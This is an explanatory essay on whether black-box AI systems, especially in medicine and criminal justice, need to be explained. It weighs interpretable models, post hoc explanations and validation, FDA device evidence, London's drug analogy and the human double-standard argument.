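# Does black-box AI need to be explained? The case against demanding explanations, and the replies

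## What it means to ask an AI system for an explanation

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical images, score loan applications and estimate which defendants the police will arrest again. Many are black boxes, meaning that the people who rely on them can see the inputs and outputs but not how the system gets from one to the other. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain how such systems reach their outputs. This work began before the field had that name. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections, already had a large explanation component.

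People disagree, especially in medicine, about whether anyone needs such an account. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable. They found no consensus across the six years and 25 journals covered, and no trend towards either side. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people use "explanation" to mean different things and have different audiences in mind.

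### What the makers of a neural network know

A neural network can estimate from a photograph of the back of the eye whether diabetes has damaged the retina. Its makers start with a large set of photographs that doctors have already labelled "damaged" or "healthy". Each photograph is stored as a list of numbers for the brightness of its pixels. The network is a long formula, calculated in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, puts each sum through a simple fixed function, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one number between 0 and 1, which the makers read as the probability of damage.

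At first the weights are random, and so the answers are worthless. Training repeats a short loop:

1. Run a labelled photograph through the formula.
2. Compare the output with the doctor's label and compute the error, *E*.
3. Work out by calculus, for every weight *w*, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made *E* smaller.
4. Move every weight a small step in the better direction (*w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step), and take the next photograph.

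After very many rounds the errors are small, and the makers stop and freeze the weights.

The developers chose the shape of the formula, have the photographs, wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, and can print every weight and redo the arithmetic for any one eye. But in general they cannot turn that arithmetic into reasons. Nobody set a weight for "bleeding". An output of 0.93 comes from millions of multiplications, few of which match anything a doctor would give as grounds for a diagnosis. As Blackman and Veerapen observe, even the most complex algorithm can in principle be described completely, but the description would be too unwieldy for any human to understand.

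### Who cannot follow it, and why

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it reached its result. A program may be opaque to a doctor but not to its engineers, or it may be opaque to them all. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reserve the term "black box" for algorithms that no person or group of people can survey. If someone halted such an algorithm in the middle of a run, nobody could explain what state it was in, how it got there, or what state would have come next.

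Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical skill in the person looking, and the scale and complexity of machine learning itself. Durán and Jongsma adopt her classification.

COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is an example of secrecy. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, its maker treats the formula as a trade secret, but the documentation suggests that people could follow it if they were allowed to see it. Publishing the formula would remove that kind of opacity, and a statistics course would fix the lack of skill. Neither would do much for the eye program, because anyone could download all its weights and still not understand it. If a company keeps a neural network secret, publishing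 it would end the secrecy but leave the network just as hard to understand.

### Three things that people call an explanation

An interpretable model is one simple enough in form that a person can read off how each input affects the output. Rudin gives one for the task COMPAS performs. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. That is the whole model. It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in data from Florida, by searching for the list of rules with the lowest value of

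(share of cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules).

With *λ* at 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that its true and false positive rates on data from Broward County are similar to those of the rule-based model.

A model with a simple form is not always easy to understand, though. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Readers can misinterpret even a short formula. In a simple model that predicts flu, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

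A post hoc explanation uses a second method to account for a black box's output afterwards, without changing the black box itself. The standard example is a heat map that colours the parts of an image that weighed most in the result. Rudin shows two such maps for a single photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

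Her more general objection is that a post hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box in every case, people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation can also match the outputs but misstate the reasons for them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American arrest data, so a second model could imitate a risk score quite well with a rule about race even if the score never used race. Lipton sees more value in these methods. A diagnostic program that points to similar past cases may give a doctor useful information without revealing how the program works.

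The third thing is a justification of the output in terms of the subject matter, such as what doctors know about hearts or lenders know about debts. Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) is an early and much-quoted demand for it. The demand arose from the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that helped doctors dose digitalis, a heart drug that is toxic at doses only slightly above the effective one. The editors who introduce Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* call the program's dosing performance excellent. It could also explain itself to some extent by translating its code into English. A doctor could learn that, for serum calcium above 10, the program set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75, but the program held no information on why calcium should matter.

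In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. One asked why the dose was temporarily reduced. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. He held the program to the standard of a human consultant. A doctor who calls in a specialist can ask whether he considered some factor and how much it counted, and she expects him to show that he used sound medical principles. Swartout held that a program in that role must "explain what it is doing and justify why it is doing it".

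He also saw that the justification was missing because a program can run without the reasoning that went into writing it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. So he built XPLAIN, which wrote the advisor automatically from a store of medical facts and a store of general principles, and recorded which of them lay behind each step. If the doctor now typed "why?" when the program requested a potassium level, the screen showed a causal chain. Low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can end in a fatal rhythm, so a patient with low potassium needs a smaller dose of digitalis.

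This remedy does not work for the eye program. Swartout had reasoning to record, but a neural network's weights come from training, without anyone giving reasons for them. An interpretable model does not supply those reasons either. The arrest rules show exactly how the prediction is made, but not why a fourth prior offence should matter. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied a borrower credit from why she is not creditworthy, two questions she might easily confuse. An accurate answer to the first may name a proxy that predicts default well but does not help cause it.

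### Testing in place of explaining

People who think explanations are unnecessary usually want testing instead. Two basic measures are sensitivity, the share of real cases a program catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears. Suppose the makers of the eye program test it on 1,000 new photographs, 100 of which show damage. If it flags 90 of the 100 damaged eyes and clears 810 of the 900 healthy ones, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. But it has also flagged the other 90 healthy eyes, so only half of its flags are right. In a clinic where just 20 people in 1,000 have the damage, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of flags would be right.

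Validation means measuring how often a system is right, or what good it does, on cases outside its training data and in the setting where people will use it. The setting is easy to neglect because developers typically split one pool of data at random into training and test sets, as Lipton notes, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Such a test doesn't measure distribution shift, the difference between the cases in that pool and the ones the system is used on. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and nothing about the patient's body. A network that uses such a shortcut can keep scoring well on images from the same source but could fail on images from new equipment.

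### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says that AI needs no explanation may mean any of these:

1. Performance is enough. If validation shows that a system works, nobody needs to know how.
2. Explanation cannot be had. The systems are too complex for anyone to follow.
3. The explanations on offer mislead. They misdescribe the system, or they win it trust it has not earned.
4. Humans do not face the same demand. Doctors and judges cannot trace their own thinking, so to require it of machines is a double standard.

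Only the claim about performance implies that a missing explanation is no loss. Durán and Jongsma defend a qualified version of it. They argue that evidence of reliability can justify a doctor in believing a result, but that she needs more than that belief to be justified in acting on it. They also hold that opacity is permanent, because any tool for looking into a black box is itself a process nobody can survey. The impossibility of explanation does little on its own to settle whether we should use these systems, since one person may conclude that we should use them regardless and another that we should keep them out of courtrooms.

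Rudin strongly criticizes post hoc explanations, but her conclusion is nearly the opposite of "AI needs no explanation". She suggests a rule against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also doubts that high-stakes problems require black boxes, and reports that she has never encountered one that did. That is one practitioner's experience, and her case is strongest for tables of meaningful facts such as ages and arrests. She grants that for images, deep networks have brought major gains and interpretability is much harder to define.

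The comparison with humans draws on Lipton's point that the reasons people give for their decisions are also post hoc explanations, and that the brain behind them is a black box. But someone who accepts the comparison could remove the double standard by asking more of doctors rather than less of machines. The comparison also doesn't show whether a given machine is any good.

The case for explainability also involves confusions. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many of its arguments assume that an unexplained tool makes the decision by itself, or that the doctor has no other evidence.

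### Who is asking

There are several ways to classify the people who may want an explanation. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists five groups: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. An engineering standard described in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) also includes bystanders, accident investigators and expert witnesses. Most of the argument concerns four of these groups, which want different things.

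The developer is looking for faults. A crude heat map that highlights the word "portable" is useful to her, however little it explains about the diagnosis. Even Rudin accepts that a post hoc method would have exposed that error.

An expert user has to combine the system's output with what she already knows. Lipton compares her to a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to send a paper. If he only names a conference, she can't weigh his knowledge against her own. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, which does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime. The judge has to account for it separately, and many judges may not know that it is missing.

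According to *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying explanation methods, the person affected may ask why the outcome occurred or what could change it. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a list of the hundred most important factors is no use to a rejected borrower who would have got the loan with another $200 of income. The regulator wants evidence that the lender complies with the law, in formal documentation that the borrower could hardly use.

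A good reason for refusing one of these requests may therefore not justify refusing another. Telling a borrower that she needed an income of $3,000 reveals the bank's threshold, which the bank may fairly want to protect, but a regulator can examine the threshold in confidence. A hospital comparing the software of two scanners may be satisfied with sensitivity and specificity, but the borrower is asking about her own application, and an average over thousands of other people's applications doesn't answer her question.

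## Cars, aspirin and lithium: using what we cannot explain

Most drivers don't know how an automatic gearbox selects a gear, and most people who work at a computer all day could not describe what its processor does. They rely on these machines anyway and usually come to no harm. People who think AI needs no explanation often start with examples like these. They argue that since nobody asks how a car works before driving it, we shouldn't need to ask how a program that reads scans works before using it.

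The comparison does show that a person can reasonably use a machine without knowing how it works. A driver needs a car that responds predictably to the wheel and pedals, brakes that someone has tested, and the ability to notice when something is wrong, but a diagram of the gearbox wouldn't make her any safer.

But a car is opaque only to its driver. When the brakes fail, a mechanic can trace the leak, an engineer can work out whether the fault lies in one part or in the design, and the manufacturer can recall every car that shares it. Nobody understands the eye program that well. If it judges a damaged eye healthy, its makers won't find a broken weight that explains the mistake. They can train it again on more photographs of the kind it got wrong and test whether the errors have become rarer. That may well work, but they still won't know what caused the errors.

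Faults in cars are also often noticed sooner than faults in diagnostic programs. A driver whose brakes have failed finds out at the next junction. A doctor whose program has missed a damaged retina may not find out until a year later, when the patient comes back with worse sight, or ever. Much of our confidence in cars comes from constant feedback, which a clinic has to set up deliberately.

The comparison with cars and drugs is also limited by what people do with the output. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, accept that people use black-box technology everywhere, citing Anthony's 2021 study of investment bankers. They see a problem when an expert has to combine her own knowledge claims with the tool's in one decision that she can defend. A gearbox produces no claims for a driver to weigh against her own, but a satnav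 comes closer. If it routes her over a bridge that she believes is closed, she would like to know whether its map includes this morning's closures, and she can't learn that from its record on other journeys.

### The argument from medicines

Drugs make a stronger comparison than cars, because there are some that no expert can explain. Alex John London, a philosopher who directs the Center for Ethics and Policy at Carnegie Mellon University, based an argument on such drugs in 2019. He argued against Swartout's demand that computer consultants justify their advice by sound principles of the field. London agrees that some fields, such as structural engineering, can meet this demand.

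Bridge engineers can explain their designs because their causal knowledge is close to complete. They know how the site, the materials and the expected traffic affect whether a bridge will stand. They have equations for these relations and can simulate a design under load accurately enough to rely on the results. So they can tell a town council why the piers have to go where they do, and why the shape of the railings is up to the council. Outsiders can then judge the decision and hold the engineers to account for it.

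London argues that medicine is in a much weaker position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. Aristotle described practitioners who know from experience that chicken is good for patients, but not that this is because it is a lean meat. He thought they often got better results than people who knew only the theory.

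Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, holds that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, and he calls London's point the best objection to his own view. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) adds paracetamol, laboratory tests and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to the list of things clinicians use without fully understanding them. But physicists and engineers can explain an MRI scanner, just as engineers can explain a car. Lithium is the better example for London's purposes because nobody fully understands how it works.

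London also argues that a plausible explanation can do more harm than having none. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Another theory, about how cancer drugs act, led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. That theory also contained false causal claims, and patients suffered as a result. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because lung cancer and death were more common in the treated group than in the control group.

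The general record of drug development is not much better than these examples. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large late-stage trials, fail there. Their developers presumably had a reason to think each one would work.

London concludes that the grounds for trust depend on the field. An explanation can show that a decision is sound when causal knowledge is nearly complete, but when that knowledge is limited, a good trial is better evidence than a plausible explanation, and putting explanation ahead of testing will harm patients. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice". He also takes a well-known pneumonia model to show the need for better validation, though its makers drew a different lesson.

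### How much the medicines show

The failed theories all explain why a treatment should work, so they are good evidence against relying on the kind of justification Swartout wanted. But the record of such justifications is mixed, because London picked theories that failed and others have held up. For example, Swartout's own program has a rule that a patient with low potassium needs less digitalis. That rule rests on a causal account of what happens in the heart, and doctors are right to act on it. So whether an explanation deserves trust may vary between areas of medicine.

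The mastectomy case has less bearing on the interpretable models that Rudin recommends. A short list of rules for predicting arrests, for example, contains no claims about causes. London's separate argument about these models is that being able to read an association doesn't tell anyone what to do with it. Suppose a hospital learns that its model treats a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient is more likely to be readmitted. The staff still don't know what the negative test indicates about the patient, or what they could change to keep her out of hospital. An overconfident analyst might even act on the association as if it were a cause.

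This is a fair warning, but it is not a reason to avoid looking inside a model for shortcuts such as the word "portable", because an association is enough for that purpose.

Chan considers the argument that, because a black-box system draws on huge sets of data, its recommendations might rest on something at least as reliable as the randomized trials behind lithium. The size of the data isn't enough to support that. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. Hospital records show what happened to patients whose doctors had reasons for choosing their treatments, and a model trained on those records also picks up the effects of those reasons. Even a million such records can give a very precise estimate of something other than the treatment's effect. The system would need a randomized trial of its own to have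 evidence comparable to lithium's.

London would agree, because his argument was never that opaque tools deserve trust as they come. He attaches conditions to their use:

1. Each system has a stated task, just as a drug has stated conditions for which doctors may prescribe it, and regulators limit its use to tasks on which someone has validated it.
2. Developers test it on several sets of data that reflect the variety of real settings, and find out under what circumstances its accuracy breaks down.
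3. Before it enters clinical practice, researchers compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, meaning one that follows patients forward from the start instead of going back over stored records. The trial has to measure results that matter clinically.
4. Once it is in use, people go on auditing it and reassess its accuracy as clinical practice changes.

London had made some of these demands earlier in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, which asked for rigorous testing by independent parties, open disclosure of whatever affects a system's performance, and strict enforcement by regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

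### What evidence the authorized devices have

In the United States, a company must give the FDA clinical evidence that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, usually from large randomized trials. Most medical AI reaches the market by another route, known as 510(k), which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. That older device may have reached the market the same way, so a line of products can trace back to one that never went through a strict trial.

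Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public documents for all 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. The FDA had cleared 877 of them through its 510(k) pathway. For 505 devices, the documents reported a study of clinical performance. For 218 they reported that no such study had been done, and for 180 they gave no information either way. Only 12 of the 505 studies were identifiably randomized, and 193 were retrospective. For about half of the studies, the documents did not give the design. They reported sensitivity for only 183 devices.

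In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of trial that London asks for. The FDA's list had grown to 1,357 devices by 5 December 2025, and they could link 34 of them to a registered clinical trial. In 28 of these trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for benefit. Three had a main measure that patients themselves would care about, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to carry on with daily life. The difference matters because a program can find disease very accurately and still do no good, for instance if it mostly finds cases that doctors would have caught in time anyway.

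Three is probably an undercount of all the outcome evidence that exists. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registered trials by following links in the FDA's own summaries, some of which they couldn't open, and companies may hold unpublished studies. Randomized trials of AI in use do exist, for example in Swedish breast screening. The study also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the shortage may be common to medical devices generally. A survival trial would be excessive for many of these products, such as software that only needs to measure the width of an artery correctly. Still, even if the true number were ten times as high, about 98% of the devices would have no trial of that kind.

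Recalls offer weak evidence that a lack of clinical studies does harm. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in Windecker and colleagues' sample, typically a little over a year after authorization. Thirteen of the 43 (30%) had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the devices still available. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also analysed 903 devices and found that those with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. But the studies might not have prevented the recalls, since a company that skimps on studies may also skimp on manufacturing. And 29 of the 43 recalled products combined software with a physical device, compared with about a quarter of all the products, so many of the recalls may have had nothing to do with AI.

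London could reply that most of these devices don't yet meet his conditions and need to be tested. He could add that even if all 1,357 devices came with heat maps to explain their outputs, we would know no more about whether patients live longer. He could also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that more than half of American hospitals had installed. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Outside researchers found this by testing the model on their own patients, without an explanation of how it worked.

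I think that answer is right as far as it goes, and it changes who can use the argument.

The comparison with lithium can support a hospital's use of an AI system it cannot explain, but only if the hospital has run trials of the system. A company that sells a system without running trials is selling something that resembles an untested compound.

### What changes after the trial

Even a good trial may be less useful for software than for a drug. Lithium is the same substance in every pharmacy. A trained network can also stay the same if its makers freeze the weights, but the data it receives may change. Windecker and colleagues distinguish population shifts, where the patients in a region change over time, from acquisition shifts, where a hospital buys a new scanner or updates an old one. Either can make an unchanged program less accurate.

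Blackman and Veerapen's *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a version of this objection. People often claim that the effect measured in a drug trial will carry over to ordinary practice, but a machine-learning model's performance can drop badly even in another hospital in the same city. The difference is one of degree, since London himself notes that patients in the clinic often differ from those in drug trials, and that doctors have to guess how age or other illnesses will alter a drug's effect. But a new scanner can change a network's output for a patient's image, though it wouldn't change how lithium affects her.

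Software companies also revise their products, so, as Abulibdeh and colleagues point out, a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. A hospital then has to decide whether the old result covers the new version, and no one can judge a small revision to a network by inspecting it, as an engineer might judge a slightly thicker beam. The FDA's partial remedy is the Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which a company specifies its intended changes in advance.

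London's answer is his fourth condition, continued auditing, which is sensible but laborious. Take again the clinic where 20 people in 1,000 have eye damage and the program, at 90% sensitivity, misses two of them. Suppose a new camera lowers the sensitivity to 80%, so that the program now misses four on average. To notice the change, doctors would have to re-examine eyes the program has cleared, which is the work it was meant to save them. Even then, four misses would be weak evidence of a decline, because at 90% sensitivity chance alone would produce four or more misses in 20 cases about 13% of the time. Among 10,000 people, the program would be expected to miss 40 cases instead of 20. The clinic could detect that difference, but by then the program would have sent about 20 extra people home with untreated damage.

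Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the comparison with drugs misguided. They observe that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because complex tools can fail in ways that someone has to understand and control. They add that our tolerance for unexplained drugs is not a model to follow, since we should be trying to find out why those drugs work. London could agree that researchers should look for explanations and still deny that patients should wait for them.

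Cinà and colleagues' more practical argument is that trials are slow and expensive and most drugs fail them, so developers should first use explanations to discard models that make no clinical sense. London uses the same failure rate to show that a plausible theory is weak evidence that a drug will work. The two positions are compatible up to a point. A developer who finds that a network depends on the word "portable" can drop it and save the cost of a trial. But she might also drop a model that is right for reasons medicine hasn't discovered yet. Surgeons who believed in radical mastectomy would have been poor judges of which models made sense. Explanations seem safer for catching crude faults than for testing whether a model agrees with current theory.

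An explanation can also let people predict a failure, which no audit can do. A structural engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold a lorry heavier than any that has crossed it, because her equations extend beyond the loads she has tested. She couldn't learn this from a record of safe crossings. Similarly, a radiologist who knows that a network depends on a mark left by one type of X-ray machine can predict trouble when the hospital orders a different type. London would use the network only in circumstances where it has passed its tests. To follow that rule, though, the hospital has to recognize when those circumstances have changed. Unless someone knows what the network responds to, nobody can say in advance whether a new machine, a software update or a different mix of patients will matter.

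## Hinton's surgeon: whether human experts explain themselves any better

Nobody can fully explain how a surgeon reaches a decision, just as nobody can fully explain how a black-box AI does. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has made the best-known argument from this comparison. In 2018 he told *WIRED* that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations of how AI systems work. He argued that people can't explain how they do most things. Employers, for example, hire partly on gut feeling, and they have to make up a story if someone demands their reasons. He wanted regulators to judge AI by its performance, using experiments to find out whether a system is biased and whether it is likely to kill fewer people than a human would.

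In 2020 Hinton turned the argument into a question on Twitter. You have cancer, and you can choose between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?

He has made similar points elsewhere. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports his example of a written number, which people and neural networks can both read without being able to say how. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he worries that the public might reject self-driving cars that cause some accidents, even if they cause fewer than human drivers do. But he doesn't oppose regulation in general. Fortune quotes him complaining that there is "hardly any regulation as it is". The podcast One Decision summarizes his warning that AI systems learn in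 ways we don't fully understand and may soon make decisions beyond our control. We have no figure comparable to the surgeon's cure rate for judging that risk.

*Framers* (2021), by Kenneth Cukier, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Francis de Véricourt, is mainly a defence of human thinking, although some writers cite it for the same view as Hinton's. It argues that people understand the world through mental models, which let them see causes and imagine alternatives, and that machines can't form such models themselves. One of its examples is halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with the help of a neural network. The book gives much of the credit to the researchers, who had decided what the network should look for. The book therefore shows that a result can be valuable even if the network that produced it is hard to follow, but it gives little support to the claim that people understand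 their own decisions no better than they understand a network's.

### What the question assumes

If the two cure rates are right and apply to the patient, choosing the human doubles the risk of not being cured, from 10% to 20%. Few people would want a law that forced them to make that choice. Some experts do hold the position Hinton was attacking. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* notes that some have recommended banning black boxes from high-stakes decisions entirely.

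But someone can want the AI surgeon to be legal and still want its maker to explain whatever can be explained. A duty to explain amounts to a ban only when no adequate explanation is possible. Hinton's question also leaves out a third option, an interpretable machine that cures 90% of patients, and Rudin would ask whether anyone had tried to build one.

Hinton's 90% is a cure rate, so it already accounts for the AI surgeon's mistakes. Most medical AI instead advises a doctor, and an accurate adviser may do little good if she rejects its sound advice and follows its errors. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* uses this point against London's argument from medicines. It argues that the benefits of AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs, so a preference for accurate black boxes over more interpretable systems may itself be a "lethal prejudice".

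### The charge of a double standard

In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords took a position close to the ban that Hinton had in mind. It said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, and it accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues object that human decision makers couldn't pass this test. Their argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining what something does. The physical stance explains it by physics and chemistry, the design stance by how its parts work together, and the intentional stance by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week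 and is saving for a house, those reasons are enough to explain her evening without mentioning her neurons.

Judges and officials explain themselves in the same way. A judge may say how much weight she gave to a defendant's record, but no court asks how her brain arrived at that weight. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that it is a double standard to demand an explanation of the inner workings of an algorithm that does a similar job.

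But unlike Hinton, who opposes a legal duty to explain, they support a right to explanation and think AI can often provide the kind of explanation that people give. In one of their examples, a driver learns from a motor insurer's program that her night-time trips raised her predicted risk, and that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. For sensitive decisions, such as parole or medical screening, they also want regular independent checks on performance, whether a person or a machine decides.

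Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the case to two premises:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Hill attacks the second premise. People and neural networks could be equally hard to follow but in different ways, and the difference might matter. We have long experience of how human surgeons go wrong. They get tired, for example, or become overconfident after a run of successes, so hospitals limit their hours and review their cases. A machine might fail on an operation that any trained human would find easy, and nobody would have thought to guard against that failure.

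### Reasons that people make up

The first premise depends on how bad people are at explaining themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a well-known experiment on this. Researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

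In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had chosen that face. Some of them mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

Zerilli and colleagues add evidence about professionals. They quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than a dishevelled one. They also cite a review of research on trials, which found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, although most of them try hard to be impartial. A judge who has already decided which outcome she thinks is fair may also search the precedents until she finds something to justify it.

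Listeners are not much better at judging reasons. Ellen Langer and colleagues (1978) had people ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. Adding "because I have to make copies" worked better than giving no reason, though everyone in the queue had to make copies. The empty reason helped only when the request was small, so people may pay more attention when more is at stake.

If human explanations are this poor, it is odd that people ask for fewer of them from humans than from machines. Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think this happens because people mistakenly believe they understand how others decide. A patient can imagine being a surgeon and weighing the risks, and she may mistake what she imagines for what her own surgeon thought.

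These experiments are good evidence that people can sincerely give false accounts of their own choices, but they are weaker evidence about surgeons. The stockings were identical, so there was no good reason to choose one over another. A surgeon deciding whether to operate has scans, test results and guidelines to consider, and she usually records her reasons before she knows the outcome. She may leave out that the patient reminds her of someone who died last month, but the scan could still have influenced her decision. The experiments don't show how often reasons like hers are false.

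### Holding people to their reasons

Even an invented reason can be useful if other people can check it. Suppose a surgeon advises against an operation and gives as her reason that the tumour has grown around an artery. Perhaps she was actually just tired. Another surgeon can still look at the scan, see whether the artery is involved, and judge whether that is a good reason not to operate.

Giving a reason also commits the surgeon to applying it in similar cases. If she operates next week on a patient whose tumour surrounds the same artery, her colleagues can ask what was different. She has to point to a relevant difference or admit that one of the two decisions was wrong. A post hoc explanation doesn't commit a black box in this way. A second program might report that the artery counted heavily in one case, but that doesn't make the black box treat the next case the same way.

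People also criticize human experts who refuse to give reasons. The Prindle Institute (2023) complains of "black-box expertise" when AI researchers give alarming estimates without showing how they reached them. Its example is Paul Christiano, who estimated about a 50% chance of catastrophe shortly after AI reaches human level. An earlier Prindle Institute article (2020) describes a hypothetical doctor who can't tell a patient why he thinks she has cancer. We wouldn't normally accept that from a doctor, so our standards for people may be higher than the double-standard argument implies.

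In some disputes the reason for a decision matters more than the accuracy of the prediction. Doctors sometimes withdraw treatment because it won't work, and sometimes because another patient needs the bed more. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, families and hospitals often conflict because nobody has made clear which reason applies. Even a correct prediction of survival doesn't settle that, so someone at the hospital has to explain it. What institutions owe the people they make decisions about is partly a legal question, and courts have begun to rule on it.

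A machine is easier to question than a surgeon in one respect. If you ask a surgeon whether she would still have operated had the patient been diabetic, she can only guess. With a machine, you can change that one entry in the input, run it again, and see exactly what it would have done. You can repeat this for a thousand imaginary patients, which would be impractical with a surgeon. These trials show how the output varies with the input, but someone who knows the medicine still has to judge whether it should vary that way.

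### A faulty sensor

Zerilli and colleagues say they knew of no one in the literature who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) make that argument in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, and they defend a double standard.

Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system that adjusted the angle of the plane's nose relied heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor failed and sent a false reading, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, all we could say is that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. An investigator needs to know that one broken sensor could produce that "belief", because engineers can fix that fault.

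Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that we sometimes explain people in this way too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we cite the disorder rather than look for a motive. But scientists usually can't trace a decision to the structure of a brain, and they can't easily rebuild a brain that decides badly. Engineers can often do both with an algorithm. People are therefore more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person does, and they should examine it more closely. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention a possible further reason for closer examination, that machines have no right to privacy, but don't develop it.

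The crash shows that intentional explanations aren't always enough. We can learn less from it about neural networks, because engineers could trace the aircraft's fault as they would a fault in a car. But some facts about a network's design are as easy to understand as the aircraft's reliance on a single sensor. The maker of an AI surgeon could tell a hospital which cameras and instruments the machine relies on, what it does if one of them fails, and whose operations it learned from. The hospital would be careless to accept a 90% cure rate without asking about these things.

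Their second argument concerns networks whose inner steps have no meaning that anyone can state. They imagine an image classifier with 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of a pixel. One of the quantities it calculates, which helps it decide whether a picture contains a dog, is

*x*₁⁷ × (1/*x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅

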